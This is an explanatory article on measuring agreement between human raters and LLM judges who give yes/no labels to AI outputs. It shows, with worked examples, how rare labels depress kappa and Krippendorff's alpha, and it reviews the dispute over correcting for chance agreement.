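# Choosing an Agreement Statistic for Small, Skewed Yes/No Judgements of AI Outputs

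## Yes/no judgements of AI outputs and four ways to score agreement

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people or programs that label the same things independently give them the same labels. Researchers who code newspaper articles, interviews or dialogue have measured it for decades. AI evaluators now need it too, because much of their evidence consists of labels. An evaluator collects model outputs, such as replies to users or transcripts of long tasks, and asks a yes/no question about each one, for example whether the model misled the user, whether it followed an unsafe instruction, or whether the reply met a given criterion. Each output is an item, and each person or model that answers the question is a rater. A language model acting as a rater is an LLM judge.

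The headline result of an evaluation is often the share of items that got a yes, which is only as reliable as the labels behind it. With a single rater, nobody can tell whether the yeses reflect the transcripts or one person's reading of the question. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey for linguists who label text, Artstein and Poesio explain that if several raters independently produce similar results, they have probably understood the guidelines in the same way and can be expected to keep doing so. If their results differ, either some of the raters are wrong or the question does not suit the material. Raters who agree can still be wrong, because they may share a prejudice.

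Agreement also matters when the judge is an LLM, because a judge that will label thousands of outputs first needs to be checked against human labels. Evaluators often run several judges together so that the quirks of one model or prompt affect the results less. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that disagreement among these judges also points to items that the rubric (the written list of criteria) fails to settle. They also reviewed 24 recent papers on LLM judges and found that authors seldom explained the choices behind their agreement figures, such as how they handled ties, invalid answers and abstentions.

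The datasets are often small, usually with two to five raters and a few dozen items. Transcripts of long tasks take a long time to read, every extra rater has to read them all, and the raters may be specialists whose time is expensive. Most answers also tend to be no, because evaluators look for misbehaviour that developers have tried to train out of the model. Rao and Callison-Burch say that rubric criteria are also "often rare" in the outputs under test.

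### Twenty transcripts and three raters

Suppose that raters A, B and C read the same twenty transcripts and say of each whether the model misled its user.

| Number of transcripts | A | B | C | Pairs of raters that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | no | no | no | 3 of 3 |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| 1 | yes | no | no | 1 of 3 |
| 1 | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 |

Five of the raters' 60 answers were yes, so the yes rate is 8.3%. This can differ from the prevalence, which is the share of transcripts in which the model actually misled its user. If only the unanimous transcript is a true case, the prevalence is 5%. If A and B also each caught a case that the other two raters missed, it is 15%, and it is higher still if all three overlooked a case among the other seventeen transcripts. The ratings alone cannot determine the prevalence. Rao and Callison-Burch use separate symbols for the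 two quantities. In one of their examples, the prevalence is 10% according to human labels, which they treat as the truth, but an LLM judge that misses half of the true cases has a yes rate of 5%. All the corrections for chance described below use yes rates, since an evaluator rarely knows the prevalence.

Average pairwise agreement is the simplest way to score the table. For each item, form every possible pair of raters and find the share of pairs that gave the same label, then average over the items. If r of the R raters said yes to an item, its agreement is

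[r(r − 1) + (R − r)(R − r − 1)] / [R(R − 1)]

The first product counts the yes–yes pairs, the second counts the no–no pairs, and the denominator counts all pairs. Each pair is counted twice in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio is unaffected. The eighteen unanimous transcripts score 1 and the two split ones score 1/3, so the average is (18 + 2/3)/20 = 0.933. This means that two raters chosen at random from a randomly chosen transcript will have given the same answer 93.3% of the time.

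Artstein and Poesio point out that averaging the agreement of each pair of raters gives the same number. A and B agree on 18 of the 20 transcripts, and C agrees with each of them on 19, so the mean of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95 is again 0.933. With two raters, the measure is ordinary percent agreement. If one is an LLM judge and the other is a human whose labels count as the truth, it is also the judge's accuracy.

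### Correcting for chance

Raters can agree without having read anything. Two people who toss coins will agree on half of the items, and if both say no at random nineteen times in twenty, they will agree on about 90%. Chance-corrected statistics subtract an estimate of this. Write A for the observed agreement and E for the chance agreement, meaning the agreement that guessing would produce. Then

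chance-corrected agreement = (A − E) / (1 − E)

The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement below chance. The well-known statistics of this kind use this formula or a very similar one, and differ mainly in how they estimate E.

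Jacob Cohen introduced Cohen's kappa in 1960 for exactly two raters. It treats each rater as a guesser with a personal yes rate. If those rates are p₁ and p₂, the two guessers both say yes with probability p₁p₂ and both say no with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

A and B each said yes to 2 of the 20 transcripts. Their chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.444. C said yes only once, so the chance agreement for A and C is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86, and their kappa is (0.95 − 0.86)/(1 − 0.86) = 0.643. B and C have the same kappa. So do the human and the LLM judge in Rao and Callison-Burch's example, whose judgements are in the same proportions as those of A and C. An evaluator who wants a single figure can average the three raters' pairwise kappas, which gives 0.577.

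Joseph Fleiss published a version for any fixed number of raters in 1971. Fleiss' kappa takes average pairwise agreement as its A, and for E it has every rater guess at the same pooled yes rate p:

E = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 5/60 the chance agreement is 0.847, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.93333 − 0.84722)/(1 − 0.84722) = 0.564.

The name "Fleiss' kappa" has misled many people. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, explains that with two raters it reduces not to Cohen's kappa but to Scott's pi, an older statistic from 1955 that also pools the two raters' answers. For A and C, Scott's pi is 0.640 and Cohen's kappa is 0.643. In Artstein and Poesio's example, two coders sort 100 utterances into two categories and agree on 70 of them. One coder puts 40% in the first category and the other puts 30%, yet the two statistics differ only slightly, with pi at 0.341 and kappa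 at 0.348. Pi can never exceed kappa, and the two are equal when both raters have the same yes rate.

In 1982, Davies and Fleiss described a true extension of Cohen's kappa to several raters. It keeps each rater's own yes rate and averages the chance agreement over all pairs of raters before correcting for it. On the twenty transcripts it gives 0.565. Artstein and Poesio prefer this kind of coefficient, or Fleiss' kappa, to an average of separate kappas. They also say the choice between individual and pooled rates should depend on whose chance agreement is being estimated. Individual rates give that of the particular people who did the rating, and a pooled rate gives that of arbitrary raters who might have done it.

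Krippendorff's alpha comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, and goes back to work that Klaus Krippendorff published in 1970. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

On complete yes/no data, the observed disagreement is the share of rater pairs that gave different labels, here 1 − 0.933 = 0.067. The expected disagreement is the probability that two answers differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all 60 answers (5 yeses and 55 noes), regardless of transcript. That probability is 2 × 5 × 55/(60 × 59) = 0.1554, so alpha is 1 − 0.0667/0.1554 = 0.571. On complete yes/no data, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only in drawing without replacement. With replacement, the probability would be 2 × 5 × 55/(60 × 60) = 0.1528, which is 1 − E in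 Fleiss' formula.

Krippendorff's guide works through a smaller case. Two observers, Meg and Owen, judge ten items and agree on six. Their twenty answers contain six 1s and fourteen 0s, so alpha is 1 − (19 × 4)/(14 × 6) = 0.095, where the 4 is the number of items on which they differ. Alpha is close to zero because two people drawing answers at random from those twenty would agree almost as often.

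Alpha can also be computed when some ratings are missing. An item with only one rating drops out, because it has no pair to compare, and every other rating stays in. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers sort twelve units into five categories, with 7 of the 48 possible ratings missing. One unit has a single rating, so 40 ratings remain usable. This helps when an expert runs out of time or an LLM judge returns an answer that can't be parsed. Missing ratings are a bigger problem when they are abstentions. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that leaving abstentions out measures agreement only on the items raters were willing to judge, and those may well be the easy ones.

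### How far apart Fleiss' kappa and alpha can be

Because the two statistics differ only in whether the first answer goes back into the bag, a short formula converts one into the other. For yes/no data with N items, R raters and no missing ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch give the exact identity

alpha = kappa + (1 − kappa) / (N × R)

where kappa is Fleiss' kappa. The derivation takes two steps. Both statistics have the same observed disagreement, 1 − A. The expected disagreement in alpha is (1 − E) × NR/(NR − 1), slightly more than the 1 − E in Fleiss' kappa, so alpha equals 1 − (1 − kappa)(NR − 1)/NR, which rearranges to the identity. On the twenty transcripts it gives 0.564 + 0.436/60 = 0.571, as before.

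Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, gets the same result by keeping Fleiss' chance agreement and raising the observed agreement slightly, from A to (1 − 1/NR) × A + 1/NR. For the twenty transcripts, this raises observed agreement from 0.9333 to 0.9344.

On complete data, alpha is therefore never below Fleiss' kappa, and the two are equal only when agreement is perfect. The gap shrinks as the number of ratings grows. With 100 items, three raters and a kappa of 0.6, Rao and Callison-Burch put it at about 0.0013, too small to show at two decimal places. The gap can be larger on small data sets, but it is limited because Fleiss' kappa on yes/no data cannot fall below −1/(R − 1). The gap therefore cannot exceed 1/(N(R − 1)), which is 0.025 for three raters and twenty items. Meg and Owen gave only twenty answers between them, so their gap is relatively large. Fleiss' kappa for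 their data is 0.048, half of alpha's 0.095. Even so, a reader is very unlikely to reject their labels at 0.048 but accept them at 0.095.

The identity fails when ratings are missing, and alpha can then be lower than Fleiss' kappa. For Krippendorff's example with seven missing ratings, Gwet reports an alpha of 0.743 and a Fleiss' kappa, adapted to allow for missing ratings, of 0.761.

With complete yes/no data, the choice between Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha makes very little difference. For the twenty transcripts, all the chance-corrected figures, including the mean of the Cohen's kappas and the Davies and Fleiss version, lie between 0.564 and 0.577. Average pairwise agreement, which is not corrected for chance, is 0.933. Whether to correct for chance therefore matters much more, and the gap can be much wider than it is here. A user of *ReCal3*, Deen Freelon's online agreement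 calculator, asked about seven coders and 34 yes/no units with an average pairwise agreement of 92.7% and an alpha of 0.099. This can happen because chance agreement is close to 1 when nearly all the answers are the same.

### Three averages with similar names

Papers report "average pairwise agreement", "average pairwise kappa" and "average pairwise correlation", which are easy to confuse. Each is calculated for every pair of raters and then averaged. The values for the twenty transcripts are as follows.

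| Pair | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.900 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| A and C | 0.950 | 0.643 | 0.688 |
| B and C | 0.950 | 0.643 | 0.688 |
| Mean | 0.933 | 0.577 | 0.607 |

The correlation is Pearson's coefficient, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. Rao and Callison-Burch show that on yes/no data it equals Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient, so reporting more than one of them adds no evidence. Cohen's kappa also equals the correlation when the two raters have the same yes rate, as A and B do. When the rates differ, kappa is closer to zero than the correlation is.

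Rao and Callison-Burch also advise reporting only one of Fleiss' kappa, alpha and the average pairwise correlation, arguing that the others add nothing beyond a small-sample correction. This is true of Fleiss' kappa and alpha, but it holds for the correlation only if all the raters have the same yes rate, a condition they state themselves. Here, C said yes half as often as A and B did, which is enough to make the average correlation 0.607 while Fleiss' kappa is 0.564. With so few yeses, a single answer can double a rater's yes rate, so we can't assume equal rates.

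The more serious mix-up is between average pairwise agreement and average pairwise kappa. *ReCal3* prints both together, so it is easy to copy the wrong one. If a paper reports "average pairwise agreement" of 0.58, its raters may have matched on 58% of pairs, which on a yes/no question is little better than tossing coins. But the figure may instead be an average kappa. A, B and C have an average kappa of 0.58, and they matched on 93% of pairs.

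## What a rare category does to kappa and alpha

On the twenty transcripts, pairs of raters gave the same answer 93.3% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.564. That figure depends on two quantities: how often pairs of raters disagree, and how rare the yeses are. Let d be the share of pairs that disagree, so that the observed agreement A is 1 − d, and let p be the pooled yes rate. Fleiss' chance agreement E is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p). Putting both into the general formula gives

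kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E) = [2p(1 − p) − d] / [2p(1 − p)] = 1 − d / [2p(1 − p)]

The denominator, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two answers picked at random from the whole data set will differ. When yeses are rare, this probability is small, so disagreements on just a few items can lower the statistic a lot. For small p the denominator is close to 2p, so halving the yes rate roughly doubles the amount subtracted from 1 if the raters disagree as often as before.

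Suppose two raters judge 200 items and disagree on ten of them. Their agreement is 95%, whatever they said about the other 190.

| Items that both raters marked yes | Yes rate p | 2p(1 − p) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.90 |
| 35 | 0.20 | 0.320 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.058 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.049 | −0.03 |

Kappa falls only from 0.90 to 0.84 as the yes rate drops from 50% to 20%, but it falls much faster at lower rates. Lowering the yes rate from 10% to 3% changes only fourteen items, from two yeses to two noes, yet kappa drops from 0.72 to 0.14. With ten disagreements, the yes rate can't go below 2.5%, because every disagreement includes a yes. At 2.5%, no item has two yeses, and kappa equals −p/(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is small. A slightly negative kappa on skewed data may therefore mean only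 that no item received two yeses.

The same arithmetic explains how the *ReCal3* user could get an alpha of 0.099 with 92.7% agreement. The two figures are consistent if only ten of the seven coders' 238 answers were in the rarer category.

Alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by its small-sample correction, but the correction has a curious effect when there is a single yes. Krippendorff's formula for yes/no data is

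alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × m / (n₀ × n₁)

where n is the number of answers, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of noes and yeses, and m counts the yes–no mismatches within items. With R raters per item, each mismatch has a weight of 1/(R − 1). If one rater says yes to one item and every other answer is no, that yes mismatches R − 1 noes, so m is 1. There are n − 1 noes and one yes, so alpha is 1 − (n − 1)/(n − 1), which is exactly zero for any number of items and raters. If nobody says yes at all, m and n₁ are both zero and alpha is 0/0, which is undefined.

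Cohen's kappa is also undefined when neither rater says yes to any item. If only one of the two raters ever says yes, kappa is exactly zero, however many yeses that rater gives.

### The two paradoxes of Feinstein and Cicchetti

In medical research, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of Cohen's kappa in 1990. First, kappa can be low despite high agreement if most answers fall into one category. Second, at the same level of agreement, kappa can be higher for raters whose yes rates differ than for raters whose yes rates are similar. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared agreement measures on made-up examples with 100 items each. Seven appear below. The counts give, in order, the items marked yes by both raters, only A, only B, and neither. The values of Fleiss' kappa come from the formula above.

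| Counts | Agreement | Yes rates of A and B | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40/9/6/45 | 85% | 49%, 46% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 80/10/5/5 | 85% | 90%, 85% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 90/5/5/0 | 90% | 95%, 95% | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 45/15/25/15 | 60% | 60%, 70% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 25/35/5/35 | 60% | 60%, 30% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 40/20/20/20 | 60% | 60%, 60% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 40/35/5/20 | 60% | 75%, 45% | 0.24 | 0.17 |

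In the top three examples, agreement is high but kappa falls. The rare answer is "no" in two of them, but this doesn't affect kappa, because 2p(1 − p) is the same for a "yes" rate of 95% as for 5%. In the 90/5/5/0 example, kappa is negative because the raters never agreed on a "no".

The usual illustration of the paradox about differing yes rates is the pair of tables 45/15/25/15 and 25/35/5/35. Both have 60% agreement, but Cohen's kappa is 0.13 when the raters' yes rates are ten points apart and 0.26 when they are thirty points apart. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, objects that most researchers would expect kappa to be higher when the yes rates are closer.

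This pair mixes two effects, however. If p₁ and p₂ are the two raters' own yes rates and p is their mean, Cohen's formula becomes

Cohen's kappa = 1 − d / [2p(1 − p) + (p₁ − p₂)²/2]

Cohen's kappa differs from Fleiss' kappa only in the squared term. A wider gap between the yes rates increases the denominator and so raises Cohen's kappa. But p also differs between the two examples, from 0.65 in one to 0.45 in the other, which is closer to one half. With the gap held at ten points, the change in p alone would have raised Cohen's kappa from 0.13 to 0.20. The wider gap accounts for the remaining 0.06, so slightly more than half of the increase comes from the data being less skewed. Fleiss' kappa, which has no term for the gap, also rises, from 0.12 to 0.19.

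The tables 40/20/20/20 and 40/35/5/20 have the same p, 0.60, and differ only in the gap between the raters' yes rates. Cohen's kappa rises from 0.17 to 0.24 with the gap, while Fleiss' kappa stays at 0.17. *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* (Hertzberg, Xu and Haber, 2006) likewise notes that Scott's pi, the two-rater form of Fleiss' kappa, does not change with such a gap. Alpha on complete data does not change either. Hertzberg and colleagues also think that an index should rise with the gap, because raters with different habits are less likely to match by chance.

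Warrens (2014), in *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa*, proved that at a fixed level of agreement below 100%, Cohen's kappa is lowest when both raters' yes rates are on the same side of one half, higher when at least one is exactly one half, and highest when they are on opposite sides. This is because chance agreement is above 0.5 in the first case, exactly 0.5 in the second and below 0.5 in the third. In examples of the three cases, all with 80% agreement, kappa is 0.52, 0.60 and 0.62. Warrens adds that the third case is rare in practice, because raters are usually experts or trained. An earlier proof, in *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010), covers the penalty for similar raters when there are several categories.

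When yeses are rare and agreement is high, the gap between the raters' yes rates hardly affects Cohen's kappa. The gap can't be larger than d, the share of items on which they disagree, because only those items can make their yes rates differ. With 95% agreement and a pooled yes rate of 5%, the largest possible gap raises kappa only from 0.474 to 0.481. Low kappas on such data are therefore almost entirely due to d and the pooled yes rate, p.

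Prevalence affects kappa through those same two quantities. Gwet calculated kappa for two raters who each recognise 90% of true yeses and 90% of true noes, and whose errors are independent. They agree on 82% of items at any prevalence, but kappa is 0.64 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.39 at 10%, 0.25 at 5% and 0.07 at 1%. At a prevalence of 1%, each rater's yes rate is still 10.8%, because each says yes to a tenth of the true noes. About eleven in twelve of their yeses are mistakes, and the two raters mostly make them on different items. Their disagreement of 0.18 is nearly as large as the 0.193 expected if they answered at random with that yes rate.

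### Sixty eyes and 53 agreements

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of skew by altering real data. Two veterinary ophthalmologists had independently examined 60 dogs for abnormalities in the angle through which fluid drains from the eye. The researchers turned the grades into a yes/no recommendation on breeding, separately for each eye. For the left eyes, both examiners said yes to 52 and no to one, and they disagreed on the other seven. Agreement was 53/60, or 88%, but Cohen's kappa was 0.18.

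Kowalska and colleagues then changed the 53 agreements to 27 yeses and 26 noes and left the seven disagreements alone. The disagreement d is 0.117 in both versions. In the original data only 7.5% of the answers were no, so the denominator in Cohen's formula is 0.142 and kappa is 1 − 0.117/0.142 = 0.18. The more even split raises the denominator to 0.503 and kappa to 1 − 0.117/0.503 = 0.77.

Two indices proposed by Byrt, Bishop and Carlin in 1993 show that the alteration changed only the skew. The bias index, the gap between the raters' yes rates, stayed at 0.08. The prevalence index, the share of items with two yeses minus the share with two noes, fell from 0.85 to 0.02. In a further simulation with agreement fixed at 88%, Kowalska and colleagues found that kappa was most stable when the share of yeses was between 25% and 75%.

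Skewed data do not always produce a low kappa, though. For the 58 right eyes, 11% of the answers were no, slightly more than for the left eyes, but the examiners disagreed on just one eye and kappa was 0.91. If they had disagreed as often as they did on the left eyes, kappa would have been about 0.4. Kowalska and colleagues therefore attribute most of the difference in kappa between the two sides to the number of disagreements. The examiners gave nine noes for the left eyes and thirteen for the right, but both said no to only one left eye, compared with six right eyes.

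### Six LLM judges and six safety criteria

In AI evaluations the rare category can be far rarer than this. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-Mini reply to two sets of queries. The first set had 300 queries asking for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness. Fifty came from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench 2024, and the rest were five variants of each with different names, places and currencies. The second set had 56 queries on violence, extremism, self-harm, crime and political uses. The researchers then used Google Translate to translate each query and reply into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

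The six judges were Claude-Haiku-4.5, Llama-3.3-70B, Command-A, Gemma-3-27B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-Mini itself. Each answered six yes/no questions about every reply: whether it refused the request, was safe, was helpful, explained its decision, gave enough warnings, and handled cultural cues appropriately. The researchers measured how consistently each judge answered across the six language versions of a reply, treating the versions as raters, and how well the six judges agreed on the same version. The results for the refusal question were as follows.

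| Judge | Regulated advice: agreement | Regulated advice: alpha | Violence: agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 99.88% | 0.86 | 96.24% | 0.92 |
| GPT | 100% | undefined | 96.12% | 0.91 |
| Haiku | 99.37% | 0.16 | 93.70% | 0.86 |
| Command-A | 99.89% | 0.00 | 95.97% | 0.91 |
| Llama | 99.78% | 0.67 | 99.35% | 0.99 |
| Gemma | 99.89% | 0.00 | 98.36% | 0.96 |

GPT-4o-Mini almost never refused the regulated-advice queries. As a judge, it gave the same answer to the refusal question every time, so its alpha is 0/0. The figures for Command-A and Gemma match what a single yes would produce among 1,800 answers, six for each of 300 replies. In a reply with one yes and five noes, ten of the fifteen pairs of answers match, so agreement is 2/3. The average over all 300 replies is then (299 + 2/3)/300 = 0.9989, and alpha is zero, as it always is when there is only one yes.

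Llama was slightly less consistent than Command-A and Gemma, yet its alpha was 0.67. Its figures are consistent with it labelling one reply a refusal in five languages and another reply a refusal in one. That would produce twice as much disagreement as a single stray yes, but five of the six yeses would be about the same reply.

Haiku and Gemini differ for another reason. Their agreement and alpha imply that each answered yes about 0.4% of the time, or roughly seven times in 1,800. Gemini's yeses were mostly about the same replies, while Haiku's were scattered. This changes agreement by only half a percentage point, but alpha is 0.86 for Gemini and 0.16 for Haiku.

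On the violence queries, GPT-4o-Mini mostly refused or gave standard safety disclaimers, so the answers to the refusal question were much more balanced. Although every judge was less consistent across languages than it had been on regulated advice, every alpha was at least 0.86. Command-A's disagreement rose from 0.11% to 4.03%, but its alpha was 0.91 because random answers would now have differed about 45% of the time.

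Even a tiny increase in the yes rate can raise alpha sharply. The researchers also had GPT-4o-Mini rewrite each regulated-advice reply in ten ways, for example more formally or more briefly. Gemma's agreement on refusal was lower across these rewrites than across languages, at 99.68%, but its alpha was 0.82 instead of 0.00. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute the more stable results to a more balanced mix of labels, but the formula for alpha implies that Gemma still said yes only about 0.9% of the time.

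Agreement between different judges followed the same pattern. On the English replies, the judges matched on refusal 99.77% of the time for regulated advice, with an alpha of 0.40, and 95.47% of the time for violence, with an alpha of 0.90. For regulated advice in Arabic the agreement was again 99.77%, but alpha was 0.60. A difference of one or two yeses among some 1,800 answers is enough to explain that. (The French and Farsi results for regulated advice are identical on all six criteria, which looks like a copying error.)

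Other low alphas in the study reflect real disputes. On whether the English regulated-advice replies were safe, alpha was −0.04 and agreement was only 73.77%. Haiku called most of these replies unsafe because it held that an LLM should not give such advice, while the other judges usually called them safe. Across all languages, Haiku matched the other judges on 45% of the safety answers. The violence queries did not always produce a high alpha either. On cultural sensitivity in English, alpha was 0.03 because the judges agreed only 53.75% of the time. The alphas alone do not distinguish these disputes from Gemma's single stray answer about refusals.

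Vishnubhotla and colleagues interpret low alphas in two ways. In explaining their choice of statistics, they warn that skewed labels can deflate alpha even if judges often match, and that raw agreement helps to distinguish real inconsistency from this effect. In discussing their results, they say that the skew has inflated raw agreement, and they accept judgements as reliable only if agreement and alpha are both high. By that standard, Llama's refusal labels are more reliable than Command-A's, although Llama contradicted itself twice as often, and GPT's answers do not count as reliable even though they were identical.

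## What chance agreement is and whether to subtract it

The kappas and alphas on skewed data are low because both statistics subtract chance agreement. For the twenty transcripts, observed agreement is 93.3%, and chance agreement by Fleiss' formula is 84.7%. Whether it makes sense to subtract that much depends on what the 84.7% represents.

Chance agreement in Cohen's kappa is based on raters guessing randomly, each saying yes at their own rate, while Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha use the yes rate pooled across raters. In S, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed in 1954, raters guess either label with equal probability, so chance agreement on a yes/no question is always one half. The three rules give these results for the twenty transcripts.

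| How raters guess | Chance agreement | Agreement after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Each at their own yes rate | 0.847 | 0.565 |
| All at the pooled yes rate | 0.847 | 0.564 |
| Evenly between yes and no | 0.500 | 0.867 |

Estimating chance agreement from each rater's own rate of yes answers gives almost the same result here as using the raters' pooled rate. It matters far more whether raters who guess mostly say no or are equally likely to say yes and no.

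### How much guessing the formula implies

Rearranging the general formula, with k for the corrected agreement, gives

A = E + (1 − E) × k

Taken literally, this describes raters who guess before they look. Their guesses match on a share E of the items, and they keep those answers. They judge only the remaining items and agree on a share k of them. On the twenty transcripts, any pair of raters would settle about seventeen by matching guesses and read only the other three. Xinshu Zhao, a communication researcher and prominent critic of these statistics, illustrates the idea by having each rater draw a marble and rate honestly only if the colours differ.

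The formula also fits a less absurd story. Suppose that two raters agree on every item that both of them judge, but that on a share h of the items at least one of them guesses. If a guess matches the other rater's answer with probability E, then

A = (1 − h) + h × E, and so 1 − h = (A − E)/(1 − E)

The corrected agreement is now the share of items on which neither rater guessed. If raters guess yes at the pooled yes rate, it is 0.564, so at least one member of a typical pair guessed on about nine of the twenty transcripts. If they guess by coin toss, it is 0.867, and the number falls to about three. Both assumptions fit the same ratings. When nearly every answer is no, a guess of "no" rarely causes a disagreement, so it takes many such guesses to explain even a few disagreements. Fewer coin tosses are needed because each one causes a disagreement half the time.

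For AI outputs, the size of the correction should depend on what raters do when they are unsure. If misbehaviour is rare and the instructions ask for clear evidence, an expert who can't tell whether a model misled its user will probably answer "no" rather than pick at random, and an LLM judge with the same instructions may do the same. Two raters who both default to "no" will often agree without having learned much from the transcripts, which is a good reason to correct heavily. But raters also answer "no" when they read a routine transcript carefully and find nothing wrong, and you can't tell from the labels alone which answers were careful judgements and which were defaults.

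Some disagreements don't involve guessing. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, question whether every text has one correct classification and argue that ambiguity can produce valid disagreement. Random guessing poorly describes Claude-Haiku-4.5's disagreement with the other judges over whether an LLM should give regulated advice.

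### The objection that honest raters guess only when they must

*Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices* (Zhao, Liu and Deng, 2012) is the most systematic critique of the guessing models. It examines 22 indices, 18 of which adjust for chance, and sets out 24 assumptions behind them, illustrated with 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities. Its main objection is that the chance-corrected indices treat raters as if they guessed deliberately and as much as possible, whereas real raters usually try to answer honestly and guess only when they can't decide.

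If chance agreement comes from guessing, it should be higher on hard tasks than on easy ones. Feng and Zhao (2016) object in *Do Not Force Agreement* that alpha's estimate moves in the opposite direction. Suppose the true share of yeses is 5%. Two raters who find the task easy and make no mistakes both have a yes rate of 5%, so E, the estimated chance agreement, is 0.905 even though neither rater guessed. Two raters who find the task impossible and toss coins have a yes rate of 50%, so E is only 0.5.

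This is a serious objection if E is meant to measure how much luck there was in the ratings. Kappa is still right at the extremes, giving 1 to the raters who made no mistakes and 0 to the coin-tossers, but it can mislead in between. Suppose that two raters each toss a coin on a fifth of the items, independently of each other, and answer the rest correctly. They are then right 90% of the time, like the raters in Gwet's calculation, whose kappa fell from 0.64 to 0.07 as yeses became rarer. Yet the share of items that both raters really judge is 64% at any prevalence. Kappa matches that share only when the data are balanced.

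### Chance as a zero point

Krippendorff replied in 2013 that most of the paradoxes came from "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language", a phrase quoted in *We Agreed to Measure Agreement* (2018), a rejoinder by Zhao, Feng, Liu and Deng. His own case for alpha doesn't assume that raters guess. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) argue that a reliability scale needs two meaningful points, perfect agreement and zero, and that zero should mean the labels have no statistical relationship to the items. Shuffling all the answers at random among the items would produce such data, even if the raters had answered carefully. On this view, E is the agreement expected in the shuffled data and doesn't describe how the raters behaved.

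Percent agreement has no such zero. Hayes and Krippendorff point out that it reaches 0% only if two observers disagree on every item, which is very unlikely if they work independently. A reader who sees "90% agreement" can't tell whether it is far above what unrelated labels would produce or no better. Their other objections matter less here. Averaging over pairs removes the limit to two observers that they object to, and a yes/no question always has two categories, so their point that agreement is harder to reach with more categories doesn't apply.

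They also reject Cohen's kappa, because its zero point depends on the two observers' separate habits. In their view, that suits a measure of association between observers, whereas reliability concerns the link between labels and items. They reject S too, because they consider it inflated when the data contain a rarely used category, as data on misbehaviour usually do.

The dispute is sharpest over an example in which two doctors test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each doctor finds one case, but they pick different people, so they agree on the other 998. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi are −0.001, and alpha is −0.0005. Zhao and colleagues treated this as a paradox. Krippendorff answered that a test with no agreed case of the disease is "totally unreliable" and that nobody should trust a doctor who treated patients based on it.

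Gwet (2013), in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, called this reply demagogic. Like Krippendorff, he was defending his own statistic, in his case the paradox-resistant coefficient AC1. He mainly argues that a measure of agreement must be high when raters agree strongly. He treats whether a test can detect a rare disease as a separate question, which needs a different study design and other methods, such as the odds ratio. He also reverses the example. If nearly everyone has the disease and each doctor judges only one person healthy, but not the same person, the coefficients are again about zero, even though the doctors agree that 998 patients have it.

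Gwet takes the reversed example as proof that the low values have little to do with the instrument. The example doesn't prove this, because Krippendorff could again reply that the doctors haven't agreed on a single healthy person. Gwet's first argument is stronger. An evaluator who asks how often two raters give the same answer should not get a number near zero when they do so 99.8% of the time.

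Krippendorff also argues that estimating reliability requires variation in the data. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, he says the sample must be large enough to represent the diversity of the phenomena under study. In a 2011 article, he proposed that researchers report two measures alongside alpha. Both measure how much information a data set holds about reliability, and they are comparable to the power of a statistical test. If every answer is no, nothing in the data shows whether the raters would recognise a yes. This is probably the best argument against relying on raw agreement alone.

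But it also counts against calling the doctors' test totally unreliable. The doctors gave only two positive results between them, and if both had been for the same person, kappa would have been 1 instead of −0.001. Data with so little variation are weak evidence of either reliability or unreliability. A coefficient near zero can mean that the labels are unrelated to the items or that there were too few yeses to tell.

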